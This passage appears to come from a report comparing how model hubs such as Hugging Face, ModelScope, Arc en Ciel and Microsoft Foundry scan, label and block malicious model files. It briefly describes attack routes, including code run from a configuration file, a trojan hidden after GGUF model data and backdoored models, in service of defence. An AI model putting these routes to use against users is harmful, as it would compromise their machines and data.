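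OpenCSG allows open uploads and has community guidelines, but Siddiq and colleagues found no documented warnings there. ModelScope's warnings about custom code appear only after the download. Anyone with a ModelScope account and an access token can publish there, according to *Push Model*, a documentation page for SWIFT, which trains models and can upload them to the hub.

A warning about custom code also misses some attacks. The vulnerability database OSV's *CVE-2026-84202* (September 2026) describes a flaw in ModelScope's own loading library. Versions up to 1.40.0 could run code from a model's configuration file, because the library let the file create arbitrary Python objects. A user could have checked every Python script in a repository and still run an attacker's code by loading the model.

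### Undocumented scanning

A hub can scan files without announcing it. Its staff may not want to tell attackers which tools to evade, or to promise a service that sometimes fails. Both studies relied on what the hubs had made public, so they can establish only that no scanning was documented. Siddiq and colleagues list ModelScope as having no scanning in their summary table, but in the text they say only that they found none documented.

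The Milan researchers uploaded their malicious test files only to Hugging Face, because it was the only hub in their comparison with scanners to test. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on Kaggle or ModelScope. With a hub's permission, a researcher could upload the harmless EICAR file and see whether the hub flags or blocks it. If it does neither, it might still have scanned the file without showing the result.

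A scan that a hub keeps secret does very little to help someone decide whether to open a file, because they don't know which formats it covers or whether a bad result would have stopped the download. The hub's staff may be protecting users by removing malware they never see, but that gives users no reason to trust any particular file that remains.

Some hubs document a check without fully explaining it. Civitai's developer page *ModelClamScan* describes an operation that runs ClamAV on a model file, but doesn't specify whether Civitai scans every upload this way or what happens to an infected file. The Chinese code-hosting service GitCode tells publishers in *Uploading Models* to wait for "platform review" and make changes if asked. That review could equally be a malware scan or a check of the description and tags.

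### A hub that blocks by default

Arc en Ciel, a small hub for image-generation models, has a much stricter rule than Hugging Face. According to Arc en Ciel's *Model Safety & Download Verification*, updated in October 2026, users can download a file only if its status is "CLEAN". A file is blocked while it waits for a scan and stays blocked if the scan fails or finds something suspicious. If a listing points to a file on another site, the hub blocks it until a copy on its own servers has passed the scan.

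The hub hashes each file and checks that its structure matches its format. Pickle files also go through ClamAV and a restricted PyTorch test, but passing both isn't enough to make them available. In the October snapshot, 15,976 of the 16,064 downloadable files were safetensors and none were pickles.

This is close to the quarantine described earlier, and shows that a hub of this size can run one. Hugging Face has about 200 repositories for every file on Arc en Ciel. Arc en Ciel also serves people who mostly want one kind of model in one format, so it can refuse pickles without losing many publishers.

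The figures come from Arc en Ciel's own database, and the hub cautions that they are not an outside audit. They are also slightly inconsistent, because the hub counts one file that exists only on another site, which its rules should block, but reports no blocked files. Readers also can't tell from that zero how many bad uploads the rule has stopped, since staff may have deleted them.

### Microsoft's model catalogue

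Cloud companies offer catalogues of models that customers can run on rented computers. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake OpenAI repository, scans some of the models in Microsoft's catalogue, which is part of Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry). It looks for malware, known software flaws, backdoors and signs of tampering, and its verification appears on the model's page. Dang, a HiddenLayer vice-president, helped write the May 2024 announcement of this arrangement.

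The arrangement covered models that Microsoft had selected, but not customers' own adapted models or models imported directly from Hugging Face, so the same catalogue could contain both scanned and unscanned models. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still described the company's malware scanning as a service for "high-visibility models".

Microsoft told users in its catalogue when a model had not been scanned, which was more honest than Hugging Face's "Safe" badge on the skops files but didn't tell users what to do. In March 2025, a Microsoft employee named Ng asked about a popular Hugging Face model that the catalogue listed as unscanned: "Does this mean it is not safe to use?" (Ng, 2025, *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*). Ng also asked whether Microsoft stored its own copy or fetched the model from its original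 source each time. A "Not checked" label would work better with a sentence explaining that the hub has no evidence about whether the model is safe.

### The hubs compared

The table gives the date of the evidence for each hub, because hubs may have changed their practices since then. "None documented" means that researchers looked for scanning in the hub's public material and did not find it. "Unclear" means that the available descriptions don't settle the point.

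| Hub | Who may publish | Formats | Scanning | What users see | Does a bad result stop the download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (2026) | Anyone with an account | Any | The hub's own checks and outside companies' | A label and separate verdicts | No, unless staff disable the repository |
| Kaggle Models (2025) | Users | Several | None documented | No documented scan result | Unclear |
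| TensorFlow Hub (2025) | Google and the community, through Kaggle | SavedModel | None documented | No documented scan result | Unclear |
| Keras Hub (2025) | Unclear | .keras | None documented | No documented scan result | Unclear |
| PyTorch Hub (2025) | Anyone on GitHub, with review for the official list | Any | None documented | A question about trusting the repository | The user decides |
| ModelScope (2025) | Anyone with an account | Several | None documented | A warning about custom code after download | Unclear |
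| OpenCSG (2025) | Users | Several | None documented | Community guidelines | Unclear |
| OpenMMLab (2025) | Contributors who pass review | Its own library's models | None documented | Reviewed code, no warnings | Reviewers can refuse a model |
| Civitai (2026) | Users | Unclear | ClamAV is available | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ollama's library (2026) | Anyone | GGUF, among others | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
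| Microsoft Foundry (2024–2026) | Microsoft selects some models and imports others | Several | HiddenLayer, for selected models | A verification, or a note that nobody scanned the model | Unclear |
| Arc en Ciel (2026) | Unclear | Safetensors and some ONNX | The hub's own checks, with ClamAV for pickles | A status such as "CLEAN" | Yes |

### Alternatives to scanning everything

A hub can reduce the risk by choosing its publishers. At OpenMMLab, a maintainer reads each contribution before it appears and can notice a suspicious script that matches no malware signature. This approach limits a hub's size. OpenMMLab had 16 repositories in the January 2026 study, while Hugging Face users created 4,898 repositories with custom code in April 2025 alone, or more than 160 a day. Reading that many submissions carefully would take a large staff.

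Users of a curated collection still have to trust the reviewers and the publishers' account security. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could take over a respected publisher's account and replace a good model with a harmful one. A hub can protect against this by reviewing every change instead of checking the publisher only once. Hugging Face's verified badges, which confirm who runs an organisation's account, don't help if somebody has stolen the login.

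Hubs can restrict file formats without reviewers, but the benefit depends on the format. TensorFlow Hub's default format, SavedModel, avoids pickle, but TensorFlow's developers warn that it is unsafe for models from untrusted sources. Keras Hub's .keras format relied on a safe mode that the Milan researchers had bypassed.

Safetensors is a stronger choice because it cannot call functions and, as Düzgün explains, its loader rejects any file with bytes that the file's description doesn't account for. That check would prevent the method used in Mir2k's GGUF files, which hid a trojan after the end of the model's data, where loading software doesn't read. If a hub accepted only safetensors, users would still have to check any scripts and chat templates that came with the weights.

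Kaggle relies partly on isolation. Its users can run a model in a notebook, a web page for writing and running code, and the code runs on Kaggle's computers. If a pickle opens a reverse shell there, the attacker reaches a temporary machine in Kaggle's data centre rather than the user's laptop. The attacker could still take any data or access keys the user had put in the notebook. The protection also ends when users download the model to run it on their own computer, which is the situation the Milan team studied.

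Cloud catalogues have the same advantage. Microsoft runs its catalogue's models inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the rest of the system, and designs its other services as if anything running there may be hostile. This mainly protects Microsoft and its other customers. A company that connects a model to its own documents or lets it run commands is responsible for limiting the damage the model can do.

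### Labels don't follow a copied model

Hugging Face stores its scan results on its own servers, not in the model file, so if someone downloads a flagged file and uploads it to another hub, the new page starts with no warning. To warn its users, the other hub would have to scan the file itself or look up its hash in a shared record.

Takedowns don't carry over between hubs either. One of the malicious timdedid models stayed on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. Hugging Face is not known to have labelled that original, so in this case there may have been no warning to carry over.

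The copy on Ollama was easy to identify because it came from an account with the same name and ThreatRoundup lists it in its summary of Düzgün's findings. But the model had a different name, qwen3-1.7b-cyber, so searching for the exact names of the disabled repositories would have missed it. KIberblick confirmed the match without downloading the model by requesting its Ollama manifest, a short list of the model's files and their hashes. Ollama could have made the same comparison automatically if it had received the hashes of files Hugging Face had disabled.

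Copying can also happen in bulk. OpenCSG gained 1,013 repositories with custom code in June 2024 and 3,863 in August, together about four-fifths of all those the January 2026 study found there. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the increase to a new feature that let the platform import thousands of repositories from elsewhere. If any of the originals had a warning, OpenCSG's users probably never saw it, since the platform had no documented warning system.

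A shared list of hashes would be an easy improvement, because hubs could check each new upload against it almost instantly. It would catch exact copies like the one on Ollama, but not files that had been altered or converted to another format. Hubs would also have to agree on what belongs on the list. If Hugging Face listed every file it had marked "Unsafe", its false alarms would spread to the other hubs. A list of only the files that staff had reviewed and disabled would be safer to act on.
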